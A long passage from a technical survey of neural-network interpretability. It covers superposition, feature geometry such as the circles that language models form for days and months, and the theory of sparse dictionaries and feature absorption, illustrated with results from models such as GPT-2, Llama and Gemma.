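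The networks tended to represent anti-correlated features, only one of which can be present at a time, in opposite directions. The calculation for two features in one dimension explains this, because that arrangement causes errors only on inputs with both features, and anti-correlated features never occur together.

This last result is hard to reconcile with the one-layer language model, whose base64 latents for letters and for digits have similar directions although they rarely fire together. The difference in loss probably explains this, since the toy network's loss includes the error on every feature, whereas a language model's loss measures only its predictions. Even with the toy loss, correlated features can form arrangements other than pairs and clusters. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that a ReLU network with fewer than six dimensions for twelve correlated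 features arranges them in a circle, because overlap between related words can help reconstruction, and that a network with six or more arranges them in opposite pairs.

### How many directions fit

Small shapes in two or three dimensions give a misleading idea of how crowded a real layer is, because when $m$ is large, an $m$-dimensional space has room for far more than $m$ nearly perpendicular directions. Levine (2026) states in *Math for AI safety* that the number of directions that fit with overlaps of at most $\varepsilon$ grows at least like $e^{c\varepsilon^2 m}$ for some constant $c$. Directions picked at random achieve this with $c$ of about 1/4.

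For a layer of 512 neurons and overlaps of up to 0.3, that gives about 100,000 directions. Doubling the layer to 1,024 neurons squares the number, to about 10 billion. Stricter limits on overlap require more dimensions. With overlaps of up to 0.1, random choice guarantees about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions.

A network may have room for the directions but be unable to read them when many features are active at once. If every pair of directions in a 512-dimensional layer overlaps by 0.044, which is about the least possible for a large set, eleven active features can raise the reading of an absent feature to 0.49 and lower the reading of a present one to 0.56. With twelve active, an absent feature can have a higher reading than a present one.

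That is the worst case, and usually some of the interference cancels. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) prove versions of both statements for the toy network with on-off features. For good arrangements of directions, the ReLU readout identifies any set of up to about $\sqrt{m}$ active features. If the active features are random, it identifies nearly every set of up to about $m/\log n$. Both bounds leave out constant factors. The results cover only which features are active, whereas the 2022 loss also depended on their strengths.

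A network that simulates a larger one must also compute with the larger network's features. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a network of 40 neurons that had to output the absolute values of 100 features. Computing one absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative, so the network could handle at most 20 features if they didn't share neurons. When the features were sparse, it handled more by having several features share the same neurons.

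According to Shi and colleagues, Adler and Shavit proved in 2024 that computing features takes a much larger network than storing them. A layer can store a number of features exponential in its width. But under fixed limits on depth and precision, a network that must be able to compute any function in certain broad families of logical functions can have only about $m^2/\log m$ outputs. An individual function may need a smaller network than this limit implies.

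Shi and colleagues also describe a dispute about a trained network. In 2025 Braun and colleagues reported that a network with 50 neurons did better on 100 separate ReLU computations than if it had done 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues found that the advantage came from the design, which had mixed the features into one another's targets as a side effect. The advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then found that a network trained on the clean task with squared error computes half the features and ignores the others. If the loss penalizes large errors more heavily, the network spreads the computation, using five to seven neurons for each feature. So whether networks learn to compute in superposition depends on the loss.

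### From toy networks to language models

The 2022 paper presents superposition as likely to carry over to real networks, but the geometry as much less certain. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) ran the most direct test since then in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, looking for a consequence of superposition that researchers could measure in language models without knowing the models' features.

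In one version of the toy network, some features are more common than others. Adjusting weight decay, a training setting that shrinks weights, controls how many features the network represents. With weak superposition, the network keeps the common features and drops the rest. Its loss is roughly the total frequency of the features it drops, so the benefit of extra width depends on how quickly frequency falls from common features to rare ones.

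With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference between them. When many directions spread out in $m$ dimensions, their average squared overlap is about $1/m$. The loss should therefore fall as $1/m$, almost regardless of the feature frequencies unless these are very uneven, and it did so in the toy networks. These networks strongly represented about $m^2/2$ features, far more than $m$.

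Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. They took its direction from its row in the output matrix, which turns the last activation vector into scores for the next token. The average squared overlap between directions fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width. After they allowed for the part of the loss that width cannot remove, the remaining loss fell as $1/m^{0.91\pm0.04}$, so doubling the width left about 53 per cent of it. They inferred an exponent of 0.88 for the Chinchilla models, which come from an earlier study of scaling.

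This is good evidence that language models have far more directions than dimensions, at least for tokens. It is weaker evidence about why the loss falls, because wider models are usually deeper too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the transformer layers also contribute errors, but they did not separate these out.

The result also doesn't show whether related features cluster, because unrelated pairs dominate the average over all pairs. Suppose that each of 50,000 tokens had ten close relatives with a cosine of 0.5. This would add only 0.00005 to the average squared overlap, which is about 0.001 for a width of 1,024, so tight clusters could exist while barely changing the average.

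*Emergent Phases of Superposition* (September 2026) corrected the assumption that a large network represents every feature. Guo, Liu and Gore trained toy networks on 10,000 equally common features and varied only the width. Although the features were interchangeable, narrow networks gave some of them directions of ordinary length and the rest directions of almost zero length. As the width grew, more features gained directions of ordinary length, until at a critical width all of them had one. The loss fell as $1/m$ only beyond that width. Even the narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions, so they too used superposition.

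To explain this, Guo and colleagues compare two costs. Dropping a feature costs the same at any width. Keeping it adds interference, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks with width. The two balance at a width of about

$$m^*\sim \bar{E}\,\log\frac{n}{\bar{E}}$$

where $\bar{E}$ is the average number of features active at once. For 50 active features out of 10,000 the expression gives 265, up to a constant factor. In their approximation the directions behave much like random ones, with no pentagons or pairs, and it predicts the measured loss well. This is compatible with the theorem about tight frames, since thousands of nearly perpendicular directions spread evenly over the whole space also form one.

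When features differ in frequency, the common ones get more room and the rare ones are the last to get a direction. The set of features a network represents could therefore depend on its width as well as its training data. However, the theory treats correlations only in a simplified form, so it offers little insight into clusters of related features.

According to the formula, the critical width grows only logarithmically with the total number of features. If a text activated 100 features at a time out of a billion, the critical width would be about 1,600, and large language models are wider than that. If their features resemble the toy ones, lack of space is unlikely to be what limits the number of features.

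## Days and months in a circle: how word statistics arrange concepts

The toy networks arranged features to limit interference, and most of those features had no meaning that could determine their positions. In language models, the arrangement sometimes follows meaning closely. The best-known example is the days of the week, which several models place on a circle in calendar order.

### How the circles came to light

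In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They excluded groups of simpler features. Latitude and longitude take up two dimensions, but they may vary independently, so they could be two separate features. Dog breeds are also separate features, because a dog has only one of them. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation of its space splits it in either of these ways.

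They searched for such features with SAEs trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. If a network represents something along a circle, a sparse dictionary tends to cover the circle with many latents that have similar directions. The researchers therefore grouped latents with similar directions and rebuilt activation vectors from one group at a time. They examined the results with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the points vary most.

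One group in GPT-2 arranged the seven days of the week in order around a circle. Other groups did the same for the months and the years of the twentieth century, and Mistral also had circles for days and months. When the researchers automatically scored 1,000 groups in GPT-2 for irreducibility, the groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. The researchers did not know why they had found so few other interpretable examples.

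### What the networks do with the circle

A circle would be convenient for calendar arithmetic, since adding two days could be a rotation by two-sevenths of a turn. Engels and colleagues tested the models on every combination in prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral got 31 of 49 right for days and 125 of 144 for months, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 has both circles but got only 8 and 10, about the same as guessing, so having the circle isn't enough to do the arithmetic.

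In Mistral and Llama, the researchers found the plane containing the circle, moved the point for one day to the position of another, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector with the one for the other day. The network evidently uses the position on the circle to identify the day, but the experiment doesn't show that it then rotates around the circle to find the answer.

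In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B instead appears to answer "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then converting 14 to February. When they copied the part of the activation vector that carries the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the network tended to answer February. Copying the sum from the month question into an addition problem made it answer 14. Even for month questions that the network got wrong, such as twenty months after October, 63 per cent of these copies produced the correct sum. The sum appears at layer 18, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

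The circle also probably does not represent continuous time. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Monday" moves Monday's point slightly towards Sunday. But Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that clock times move a day's point by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" move the point about as far as clock times do. Moving a day's point halfway to its neighbour changed Llama's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours.

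Gupta and colleagues also examined weekdays in ordinary web text. After they removed the shift that the preceding text causes equally in all seven days, the points formed seven clusters with few points between them. They conclude that the network has seven discrete states arranged in a circle. Weekdays are already discrete, so the conclusion may not extend to something like colour. The result gives the unlimited-dictionary conjecture some support, because a dictionary can list seven states, although the list would not include their order.

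### Mendel's argument about order

That omission is the subject of Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, which Jake Mendel wrote in 2024 in response to an early version of the circle results. Mendel imagines someone with a perfect dictionary explaining an activation space to a listener. The person describes 100 million features in plain words and says that each activation vector is a weighted sum of the directions of the features present. The person doesn't say where the directions point, because under the superposition hypothesis any set of nearly perpendicular directions should work. If this were a full explanation, the listener could use it to build a space that works just as well.

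Mendel argues that the copy would be worse, because the listener would not know to put Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday. This argument depends on the order of the days, not on their directions being similar. The usual account of superposition explains why features would have directions that overlap little, but it doesn't explain calendar order. The speaker could send the dictionary's directions as a table of numbers, but Mendel doesn't count this as an explanation, since sending the network's weights would work too.

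Mendel suspects that such structure is common. Researchers may have noticed circles first because two dimensions are easy to plot and they already knew of circles in networks trained on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Feature splitting and the clusters in maps of latents also suggest that location carries meaning. Mendel thinks a new theory will quite likely replace superposition eventually, rather than add to it.

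Mendel concedes, however, that a more sophisticated explanation might also specify the correlations between features, and that this might be enough to determine the structure that matters. Elhage and colleagues had already shown that correlations affect the geometry of toy networks. The question is whether the correlations in real text are enough to put the months in order.

### Interference that helps

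*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* tests this with a network whose features are words. The researchers took passages of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each passage, they recorded which of 10,000 common words appear as a list of zeros and ones, known as a bag of words, which ignores word order and repetition. They used 1.6 million of these lists to train the 2022 toy network to compress each list into $m$ numbers and then restore it. The true features are known, as in the earlier experiments, but their correlations come from real text.

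The network's output for word $i$ is

$$\hat f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|\mathbf{w}_i\|^2 f_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)\,f_j+b_i\Big)$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise, $\mathbf{w}_i$ is its direction, and $b_i$ is a bias. The sum over the other words is the interference. The 2022 account treats it mainly as noise. But if the words that contribute to the sum tend to appear alongside word $i$, they are evidence that word $i$ is present, and the interference can improve the output.

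If two words always appear together and the network must compress them into one number, it can give each word a weight of $1/\sqrt2$. When both are present, the stored number is $\sqrt2$, and each word's output is $\sqrt2\times1/\sqrt2=1$, the correct value. Half of each output comes from the word itself and half from interference from the other word. If only one word appeared, the network would output one half for both, but this never happens in such data.

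This solution also needs smaller weights. The squared weights add up to 1, compared with 2 if each word had its own dimension and a weight of 1. Something similar holds for larger networks. To filter out interference and still recover each word at full strength, a network needs directions of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to about $d$, the number of words. A network that exploits correlations can instead project the data onto the $m$ directions along which they vary most. The matrix $W^\top W$ is then a projection with $m$ eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so

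$$\|W\|_F^2=\mathrm{tr}(W^\top W)=m$$

With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 for filtering and 1,000 for projection. Weight decay penalises this total, so it favours projection. But projection restores the data perfectly only if they vary along no more than $m$ directions. Real text only comes close to this, so the network still needs the ReLU to remove some of the remaining interference.

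### Months, Christmas and the Beatles

In Wikipedia, "January" appears with "February" and "December" more often than with "August". PCA on the months in the raw word lists, without any network, already produced a circle. The directions that a network with $m=1{,}000$ had learned for the months formed the same circle, and no two of them were at right angles. A linear decoder, with no ReLU, recovered the months from the compressed vector with an $R^2$ of 0.98, where $R^2$ is the share of a word's variation that the decoder reproduces.

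Since the circle is already present in the word statistics of the text, finding one in a network is not evidence that it developed for a particular purpose. This is consistent with GPT-2, which has the circles but can't do arithmetic with days and months.

The direction for "Christmas" points towards the winter months. If "Christmas" is the only word in the list, the network outputs about 0.2 for it instead of 1. In a real passage, words such as "December" and "Day" raise the output. If all twelve months are present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel because their directions are spread around the circle. If a passage mentions December but not Christmas, the ReLU and a negative bias suppress the false signal for "Christmas".

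Recovering "Beatles" depends even more on context. The network recovers almost nothing of the word when it appears alone, but in real passages the $R^2$ for "Beatles" and the band members' surnames is above 0.5. Interference improved the output in 81 per cent of the validation samples that contained "Beatles".

The researchers also counted how many words a network with 800 dimensions represents in linear and non-linear superposition, using an $R^2$ of 0.5 as the threshold. The 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, meaning that their directions overlap but a linear decoder can still recover them. Another 4,073 were in non-linear superposition, where recovery needs something like a ReLU. The remaining 5,400 or so presumably missed the threshold with either decoder. The layer has enough dimensions to give each of the 522 linearly recoverable words its own, so representing more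 words than dimensions still depended on the ReLU, even if helpful interference made recovery easier.

The same networks produced clusters of related words, such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters were distinct at 200 dimensions and weaker at 800, but returned at 800 when the researchers added weight decay. Even words with an $R^2$ below 0.3 formed clusters. The network had put these words near related ones but could not recover most of their individual variation. A tight cluster alone is therefore weak evidence that a network keeps the differences between its members, which is a reason for caution about the clusters of latents in the one-layer language model.

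### What happens to the circle when there is more room

As $m$ grows, the months' directions become closer to perpendicular and the circle disappears. In the limiting case of the paper's artificial example, which has twelve correlated features, a network with twelve dimensions gives each feature its own dimension. In the Wikipedia networks, the months lose their circle at a size where the first ten Roman numerals still overlap and keep their order. The researchers suggest that months are more frequent, so training gives them nearly perpendicular directions at a smaller $m$.

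Elhage and colleagues imagined a larger network with a neuron for every feature. If it behaved like these autoencoders, it would represent the months as twelve perpendicular directions instead of a circle, and their order would be lost. Structured superposition would then be a by-product of compression, and the idealised set of features would have no geometry to explain. Enlarging the dictionary, by contrast, doesn't change the network, so a dictionary of unlimited size trained on a real language model would still find the months in whatever arrangement that model uses.

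It is uncertain whether language models would lose their circles in the same way. Guo and colleagues estimate that lack of space probably does not limit the number of features in large models, yet models with thousands of dimensions still have circles. Weight decay might explain this. Or the autoencoder's loss may be misleading, because it rewards the network for restoring each word separately, which makes perpendicular directions best once there is enough room.

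Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied word embeddings, for which the training goal is different. Roughly speaking, training makes the dot product of two words' vectors match how much more often the words appear together than chance would predict. Suppose this score is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. Then these vectors match every score exactly:

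$$\text{winter}=(1,0),\quad \text{spring}=(0,1),\quad \text{summer}=(-1,0),\quad \text{autumn}=(0,-1)$$

The seasons lie on a circle in order, and extra dimensions would not change this, because the dot products would still have to match.

For the months, the score depends mainly on the number of months between them. Karkada and colleagues proved that if it depends on nothing else, each month's vector consists of sines and cosines of its position in the year:

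$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{12}}\,\big(a_1\cos\theta,\;a_1\sin\theta,\;a_2\cos2\theta,\;a_2\sin2\theta,\;\ldots\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the month's angle on the calendar and the numbers $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ depend on the text. With the scores they measured, the once-a-year wave is the largest, which gives a circle with smaller ripples. The result holds even if the embedding has as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words. So for this kind of training, the circle does not depend on a lack of room.

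Karkada and colleagues then deleted all the statistics about months appearing together. The circle still appeared in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" appears more often with "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the months' order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not restore it.

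The reasoning also works for musical chords. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, applied it to major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. The chord statistics stay roughly the same when every chord moves up or down by the same amount. They predicted how embeddings would arrange the chords, and the average cosine similarity with the real arrangement was 0.98. They say only that the activations of language models might follow the same rule.

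Language models are instead trained to predict the next token. Months that are close together in the year tend to precede similar words, so a model has some reason to keep their directions similar even when it has plenty of room. This makes it more likely that the circle would survive in a much wider model. Training otherwise identical language models at several widths and measuring the overlap between the months' directions would test this directly.

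### Features that mark presence and features that carry a value

Correlations in the data cannot explain every circle, because networks trained on modular addition arrange numbers in circles even when no number appears with any other more often than chance. To account for this, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* distinguishes two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature marks a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can detect, such as whether the token is "cat". A value-coding feature carries a number that a linear readout can recover, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle. Plotting latitude against longitude gives a map, and plotting cosine against sine gives a circle, whether or not the network uses superposition.

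The researchers trained two small networks to show this. One learned the relative positions of pairs of the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. A linear probe fitted to the coordinates of some cities then predicted those of the others with an $R^2$ of 0.98. The other network learned addition modulo 113, in which 112 plus 2 is 1. No pair of inputs appeared twice in either task.

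The researchers identified the directions that carry the coordinates for the cities and the relevant sines and cosines for the numbers. They then tested each network with only those directions intact, replacing over 90 per cent of the dimensions with their averages, and again with only those directions removed.

| What the researchers kept | Accuracy on city directions | Accuracy on addition modulo 113 |
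|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding directions | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except the value-coding directions | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The networks therefore compute almost entirely with these values. They form circles and maps because the task requires them, whereas the Wikipedia network's circle of months comes from which words appear together.

This distinction affects how strongly the circles count against the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that every feature is a single direction. The Wikipedia network produces its circle from twelve ordinary features with one direction each, so a circle alone doesn't refute the hypothesis, although Engels and colleagues took the circles as evidence against it. Value-coding features may be a greater problem. Doubling the strength of an "Arabic script" feature should mean more evidence of Arabic script, but doubling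 a cosine gives the cosine of a different angle, or a number that is not the cosine of any angle.

To tell the two kinds apart, the researchers suggest checking whether the arrangement matches which features are active together. This works for their own examples but not for months in a language model, because months correlate cyclically in text and are also useful for calendar arithmetic. Interventions are more informative here. Llama's weekday circle has empty gaps between the days, and the model uses ordinary addition instead of rotation, which suggests that the circle is an arrangement of presence-coding features.

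Llama does seem to use value-coding circles for the sum itself. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons at layer 18 that represent the sum as angles on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent. The same model can therefore have one circle that mostly reflects its training text and others that it uses to calculate.

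### How much of Mendel's argument survives

The study explains the order of the months in the autoencoder. Correlations in the text and a narrow enough layer are sufficient to produce it, with no addition to the theory of superposition. The researchers got similar results on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, where the days of the week formed a circle. A small transformer trained to report which words had already appeared in a text also developed clusters and a circle of months.

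It is less clear that correlations count as an explanation in Mendel's sense. Mendel was unsure whether a person can understand a large table of correlations. A later review of the Apollo Research post objects that allowing correlations is "giving the entire game away", because they contain nearly all the interesting information in the directions. The sizes of the two tables support this objection. For 10,000 words there are about 50 million pairwise correlations, while the directions in a layer of 1,000 dimensions take only 10 million numbers to write down. Mendel had already rejected the shorter table, the one of directions, as an explanation.

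The months are a better case. If the correlation between two different months depends only on the interval between them, six numbers can replace all 66 correlations, and it follows mathematically that the months form a circle. A listener could use the same rule to put Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday. But no comparably short rule exists for the clusters of sports or medical terms, which make up much more of the structure that Mendel wanted to explain.

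A bag of words also differs from a language model's activation vector. Each list in the Wikipedia experiment covers a whole passage, so "December" and "Christmas" can be active together and support each other. Engels and colleagues found their circles at individual tokens, and a token that is "Monday" is not also "Tuesday". The two features can hardly help each other, so helpful interference may not be what puts weekdays in order in a language model. The embedding account avoids this problem because it requires only that neighbouring days appear in similar contexts. Bricken and colleagues' idea that features with similar effects on the output have similar directions also avoids it. All three accounts can explain the same circle, so its shape alone cannot show which is right.

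## What a dictionary of unlimited size returns in theory

The conjecture is about a limit, so one way to test it is to calculate that limit. The calculation needs only a set of data points and the loss that dictionary learning minimises, not a language model. For the standard loss, the result is fairly simple and is not a list of concepts.

### Why spare latents go to combinations

As with Smith's coloured shapes, the L1 term is smaller when a single latent represents a combination of features than when a separate latent represents each one. If two features at right angles are both active at strength 1, the L1 term for the activation vector $(1,\,1)$ is 2 with separate latents and about 1.41 with one latent that points in the vector's direction. A dictionary needs a third latent to get this reduction, because it already needs two for inputs with only one feature.

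An ordinary ReLU encoder is able to do this. Let the three activities be

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\qquad \sqrt2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

The latents take the values 1, 0 and 0 for the input $(1,\,0)$, 0, 1 and 0 for $(0,\,1)$, and 0, 0 and 1.41 for $(1,\,1)$. Each of these inputs turns on exactly one latent, and no latent fires every time feature 1 is present. This relies on the features having fixed strengths. If feature 1 appears alone at strength 2, the combination latent also fires and makes the copy inaccurate.

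Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, credits an early version of this argument to a 2024 forum post by Demian Till. Till added that a dictionary may represent common combinations instead of rare features. With a penalty of 0.2 per unit of activity and features of strength 1, a spare latent lowers the loss more by covering a combination of two features than by covering a third feature once the combination is about 7.6 times as common as that feature. Readers of the post extended the argument to the limit that Karvonen and colleagues also describe, where each input activates only one latent. One reader doubted that a real encoder could reach this limit, since latents for neighbouring directions would also fire.

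### One latent for each data point

Dorrell's paper works out the limit precisely. It uses the loss of Bricken and colleagues, averaged over $N$ activation vectors, with a penalty of $2\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$ to simplify the formulas below. Dorrell also leaves out the encoder, so the activities are whichever non-negative numbers minimise the loss.

With a small dictionary, this problem can have many local minima, where training gets stuck although a better dictionary exists. Bach, Mairal and Ponce (2008), in *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations*, showed that removing the limit on size makes a broad family of such problems convex, so every local minimum is also a global one. Dorrell proves this for the loss above, after rewriting it in terms of how similar the latent activities are for each pair of data points. For $N$ data points, a dictionary of $N(N+1)/2$ latents is always large enough.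 That would be about $3\times10^{19}$ latents for the 8 billion activation vectors from the one-layer model, and Dorrell calls the setting unrealistic. Bach and colleagues also warned that a convex problem can still take exponential time to solve.

The optimum itself needs far fewer latents. For a data point at distance $r$ from the bias, the activities of the latents that reproduce it must add up to at least $r$, because each direction has length one and a path made of several straight segments is never shorter than the direct line. One latent that points straight at the data point achieves $r$, so giving every data point its own latent minimises the penalty for all of them. Bach and colleagues had found the same thing for their version of the problem, and called the results "trivial dictionary solutions" because the dictionary is a copy of the data.

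The copy is slightly too short, because the penalty shrinks every activity. Minimising $(r-a)^2+2\lambda a$ gives an activity of

$$a=\max(r-\lambda,\;0)$$

For $r=3$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the activity is 2.5 and the loss is 2.75, compared with 3 for a perfect copy. A data point less than $\lambda$ away from the bias gets no latent.

### Shared rays and the end of growth

The optimum can need fewer than $N$ latents, because two data points in the same direction from the bias can share one latent with different activities. The smallest optimal dictionary therefore has one latent for each ray (half-line from the bias) that contains a data point further than $\lambda$ from the bias. When $\lambda$ is small, the best bias is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data.

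Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points that form a cross in two dimensions. The bias settled in the middle of the cross, and only four latents were ever active, one for each arm. If the data lie along a single line, there are at most two rays, so two latents are enough however many the researcher provides. This is consistent with a 2025 result from Sun and colleagues, cited by Dorrell, that SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 contain pairs of latents with opposite directions that fire on 10 to 50 per cent of inputs.

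There is also a simple test for whether a dictionary has stopped growing. Suppose the residual of one data point, the part the dictionary fails to reproduce, has length $s$. Adding a latent that points along the residual, with a tiny activity $\varepsilon$ on that data point, changes that point's loss by about $-2s\varepsilon+2\lambda\varepsilon$, so the new latent helps if $s$ is greater than $\lambda$. Dorrell proves that a locally optimal dictionary whose residuals are all at most $\lambda$ is globally optimal, so no number of extra latents would improve it.

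A dictionary of the two features from the first example fails this test. If the bias is zero and each feature has its own latent, the penalty reduces both activities on $(1,\,1)$ to $1-\lambda$, which leaves a residual of $(\lambda,\,\lambda)$ with length $1.41\lambda$. So the dictionary keeps growing even though it already contains exactly the true features. More generally, $k$ active features at right angles leave a residual of length $\sqrt{k}\,\lambda$, and a dictionary of true features passes only if no two are ever active together.

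The number of latents could level off in a network whose activation vectors lay on a modest number of rays. But in language models, several features can be active at once. 100 on-off features, active three at a time, form 161,700 combinations, each with its own ray. If the features' strengths also vary continuously, the number of rays is limited only by the number of data points.

The gains from enlarging the dictionary do become small. For a data point at distance 1 and $\lambda=0.1$, a latent whose direction is off by 5 degrees gives a loss less than 4 per cent above the optimum. A series of increasingly large dictionaries might therefore appear to settle long before the mathematical limit, at a size that depends on $\lambda$ and on the smallest improvement the researcher can detect.

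### Why "dog" and "labrador" cannot both survive

Nobody trains a dictionary with a latent for every data point. Dorrell's other main result is more relevant to practice, because it holds for dictionaries of any size. It gives conditions that every locally optimal dictionary must meet, and the simplest concerns two latents whose directions are at an angle $\theta$:

$$1-\cos\theta\;\le\;\frac{\text{highest activity of the second latent while the first is off}}{\text{average activity of the second latent}}$$

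Suppose the first latent is "dog" and the second is "labrador". If "labrador" fires only when "dog" does, the right-hand side is zero, so $\cos\theta$ must be 1 and the two latents have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain one latent that fires on every dog and a separate one that fires on every labrador.

Independent features easily satisfy this condition. If a latent fires at strength 1 on 1 per cent of inputs, and at least once while the other latent is off, the right-hand side is 100, while the left-hand side is never more than 2. The six latents for Smith's colours and shapes should therefore be stable in a dictionary with no extra latents. But a parent and child concept are unstable even when the dictionary has exactly the right number of latents.

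If the "dog" and "labrador" latents are at right angles, a labrador gives the vector $(1,\,1)$ and a loss of 2. If the labrador latent turns to point at $(1,\,1)$, the dog latent no longer has to fire on labradors and the loss falls to 1.41. The dog latent now means "any dog except a labrador". This is feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire where a more specific one already covers the case. Alternatively, the dictionary can drop "dog" and have one latent per breed, which is feature splitting. In both cases, the resulting latents never fire together, and Dorrell regards absorption as a kind of splitting in which one category is "none of the others".

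If the dictionary leaves out the labrador latent, the dog latent still doesn't stay pure. By a similar condition on residuals, its direction must tilt towards the labrador feature until the dog latent has absorbed that feature.

Splitting is therefore poor evidence about whether a network has broad concepts. A network might use a general feature for base64 text and a more specific one for digits within it, and an optimal dictionary still could not show both.

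### First letters in Gemma

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named absorption and looked for it in real SAEs. They began with an artificial case with four orthogonal features and an SAE with exactly four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing on those inputs, and the latent for feature 1 came to represent the directions of both features.

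They also proved that absorption lowers the loss. Their proof lets the absorbing direction grow longer than one, which exaggerates the reduction. With the usual constraint that directions have length one, the loss on an input with both features falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1, so absorption still lowers it.

The experiments on language models used a property with a definite right answer, the first letter of a word. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, was given prompts such as "dog has the first letter:", and the experiments examined its activation vector at "dog". A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activation vectors, recovered the letter better than the matching latent in any of the SAEs. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

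In one SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines how many of these words it detects with how rarely it fires on others, is 0.81 out of 1. But it does not fire on "short", while latent 1085 fires on variants of that word. Latent 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with that of the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. Because it fires about five times as strongly, it still contributes a similar amount of "starts with S".

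Switching off latent 1085 reduced the network's preference for the right letter far more than switching off any other latent did. When the researchers first removed the part of the latent's direction that lies along the probe, switching the latent off had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the network was using the general feature and that the SAE had moved it into the latent for "short".

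Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and a smaller number they trained on Qwen and Llama models. Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption. The measured rates are probably underestimates, because a case counts only when the main latent doesn't fire at all and a single other latent clearly replaces it. In their artificial data, the general latent often fired weakly instead of switching off, for example at 0.22 when the feature's true strength was 1.

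A larger dictionary therefore does not solve this problem, which matters to anyone hoping to list everything a network represents. Someone could find a latent that seems to fire whenever a model is being deceptive, and not know that it fails to fire in certain cases that more specific latents have absorbed.

### A check on GPT-2

Dorrell tested the conditions on an SAE with 24,576 latents that Joseph Bloom had trained on layer 8 of GPT-2. On 65,024 tokens of OpenWebText, the kind of text used in training, about 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5 per cent of tokens. They form about 14 million ordered pairs, and none violated the condition. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 per cent gave 8,800 latents and 77 million pairs, again without a violation.

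Passing is easier than it appears from these numbers. If "labrador" is rare, a single token on which it fires without "dog" can be enough to pass, and a real SAE makes many small errors that could produce such a token. The rarest latents, which are the most likely to be children, also fell below the threshold. Because the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, an SAE that meets them may still be far from optimal.

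The comparisons with other data are therefore more informative. When Dorrell applied the same SAE to other layers of GPT-2, he found 146 violations at layer 4, 22 at layer 6, none at layers 7 and 9, and 3 at layer 10. There were no violations on English Wikipedia, but there were some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One latent fires on foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French Wikipedia, it fires so widely that a latent for words like "as" and "like" fires only when it does, although the two almost never fire together in English text.

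The best dictionary depends on both the network and the text the researcher collects. A dictionary that meets the conditions for English text can therefore fail them for French, even at the same layer of the same network.

### An ideal set that sorts the data

Taken literally, the conjecture is partly right. For a given sample of activation vectors and a given $\lambda$, there is an ideal set of directions that dictionary learning would return at unlimited size. But this set groups the vectors by their direction from the bias and does not list the concepts that the network combined to produce them. The set would grow with more text, because the new vectors would add new directions.

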